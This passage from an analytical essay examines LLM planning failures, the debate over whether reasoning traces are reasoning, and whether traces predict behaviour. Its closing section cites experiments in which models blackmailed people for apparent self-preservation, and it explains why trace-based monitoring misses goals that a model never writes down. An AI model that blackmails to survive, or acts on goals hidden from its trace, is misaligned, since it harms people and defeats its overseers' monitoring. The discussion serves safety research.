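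An ordinary planning program with a stored list of goals could pass all three tests. Passing would therefore show that a stated subgoal plays the same role in producing later steps as an intention would, but not that the model has desires or experiences.

### Goals that could not be reached

A model can also fail the reasons test by never giving up, the opposite of underthinking. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested models on 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The five domains were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers, and placing hospital patients. The models read the tasks in plain language, while a program checked every action against a formal version they couldn't see.

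The researchers made the impossible tasks by changing solvable ones slightly. For example, they removed the only truck in the destination city, asked for a tower in which the blocks would have to form a loop, or cut a server's capacity below the traffic it had to handle.

They tested four models with six prompting methods, in which the model wrote a complete plan, and three agent designs, in which it acted one step at a time. In both settings, the model had a way to declare a task unsolvable. Running every combination on every task gave 1,800 runs, 360 of them on impossible tasks:

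| Model | Best score on solvable tasks | Impossible tasks recognised, full plan (of 60 runs) | Impossible tasks recognised, step by step (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 0 | 1 |

In total, the models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs, so 32 of their 33 declarations were correct. They had some ability to spot impossible tasks but hardly ever declared a task impossible. Thirteen of the 32 correct declarations came from one task in which the robot could never pick up a ball.

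When acting step by step, the models could inspect the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. About nine in ten of their failures on impossible tasks ended with a forbidden action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare the models to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. But a forbidden action ended the run at once, so the models had no chance to revise their plans in response to the error.

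The models may have kept their goals because they failed to work out that the goals were impossible. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent should keep its goal in that case, so these results don't show that the models held on to goals they believed were impossible. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell a model that the only truck is gone and the package can't arrive, then check whether it still tries to deliver the package.

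The researchers chose four older models because they don't write long traces before answering. They ran each combination only once per task, and ten impossible tasks are too few for a precise rate. Reasoning models may do better, although Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

### Whether traces are reasoning

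The three tests assume that the content of a trace might matter. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that readers have no good grounds for relying on that content. They accept that writing a trace helps models reach correct answers and that parts of it can make sense to a reader. But a model trained on human text will tend to produce remarks such as "aha" and "wait a minute", whether or not they match its computation. They also report an experiment in which people who saw a trace became more likely to accept a wrong answer.

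The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from models of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the search algorithm A* running on it, and a correct path. A* repeatedly expands the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. It follows fixed rules, so a program can check every line of a log.

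For a second version, they swapped the logs between mazes. The model then learned from a maze, a log of a search through some other maze, and the correct path for the first one. The figures give accuracy on new mazes of the same type (in per cent):

| Type of maze | No logs | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Randomly placed walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |

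The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log before a correct path, yet they were more accurate than the models trained on correct logs. Reinforcement learning on correct paths also did not always keep the logs valid. On the mazes with random walls, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came after a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, accuracy rose and the share of valid logs stayed at about 98%.

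Swapped logs therefore show that a trace can help a model without describing the problem the model is solving. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than correct content. When they mixed correct and swapped logs, accuracy fell, then recovered once nearly all the logs were swapped.

The results don't show that models ignore a meaningful log when they have learned to write one. A model that relies on its log will carry the log's errors into its answer, and training on swapped logs doesn't reward that reliance. This could explain why training on correct logs led to lower accuracy on the harder mazes. The standard for a valid log is also strict, since one wrong line makes the whole log invalid. If a log had 300 lines and the model got each one right 99.9% of the time, only about 74% of its logs would be valid.

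In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend the opposite view on philosophical grounds. They describe reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this ability can consist entirely in behaviour. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, but they also build on what they have written, test different routes and correct mistakes. People also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and often use a method without understanding why it works. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models' reasoning is brittle because it lacks common sense and a grounding in experience.

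Neither paper responds to the other, but each contains material for a reply. Kempt and Lavie could reply that Kambhampati and colleagues set too high a standard, since people also reach right answers through faulty steps and are still considered to be reasoning. They could add that the maze models learned to copy search logs, whereas a reasoning model can use or reject an earlier result. Interventions on larger models support this reply. When Hao and colleagues inserted into DeepSeek-R1's trace a reason to leave Einstein off a list of scientists, the model usually left him off, so the content of the trace affected the answer.

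The best objection to the behavioural definition is that it is too broad. A model trained on swapped logs writes a long, orderly search of one maze and then solves a new one. From the outside, it still seems to have thought the problem through. Resembling someone who thinks aloud and then getting the right answer can't be enough to show that the text contains the reasoning. Kempt and Lavie could answer that this model never builds on its own text, but showing this requires an experiment on the model, not just a reading of the trace.

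Both sides could be right about their main claims, because a process may deserve to be called reasoning even if its text misleads readers. Kempt and Lavie themselves see little reason so far to think that traces express an underlying symbolic process. Whether or not the process is called reasoning, predicting if a model will pursue a stated subgoal requires knowing how that model does on the three tests for that kind of task.

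### Using a trace to foresee behaviour

A stated plan is good evidence about the next few steps. In the 66666 trace, for example, the first plan predicted the next steps but not the final answer. A plan is weaker evidence about distant steps because the model has more chances to make a mistake, learn something new or write another plan before reaching them. Agents on Mind2Web likewise kept to far fewer of their long plans than their short ones.

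An action can be better evidence than a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues treat tool calls separately from the rest of a trace because a call commits the agent to an action outside the model, sometimes irreversibly. They advise against relying on traces for safety monitoring and prefer to verify the solution or decision itself. Kempt and Lavie see more promise in having a second model check the reasoning as it is generated, though they warn that this is resource-intensive and can fail.

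If a trace doesn't mention a goal, the model may still act on it. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone reads the trace, that a model will pursue some goal $G$. Let $m$ be the chance that it mentions $G$ if it is going to pursue it, and $f$ the chance that it mentions $G$ if it isn't. After reading a trace with no mention of $G$, the chance is

$$P(G \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{p\,(1-m)}{p\,(1-m) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

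Suppose a model has a 20% chance of pursuing a goal ($p$), and that it mentions the goal in 40% of traces when it will pursue it ($m$) and in 2% when it won't ($f$). A mention then raises the chance that the model will pursue the goal from 20% to 83%, but the absence of a mention lowers it only to 13%. The blackmail experiments illustrate that a missing mention is weak evidence, since removing statements about survival from the traces hardly changed how often the models went on to blackmail.

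As models write down less of their work, the absence of a goal from a trace becomes weaker evidence that the model isn't pursuing it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. If $m$ in the example fell from 40% to 10%, a trace that didn't mention the goal would leave the goal's probability at 19%, close to its starting value.
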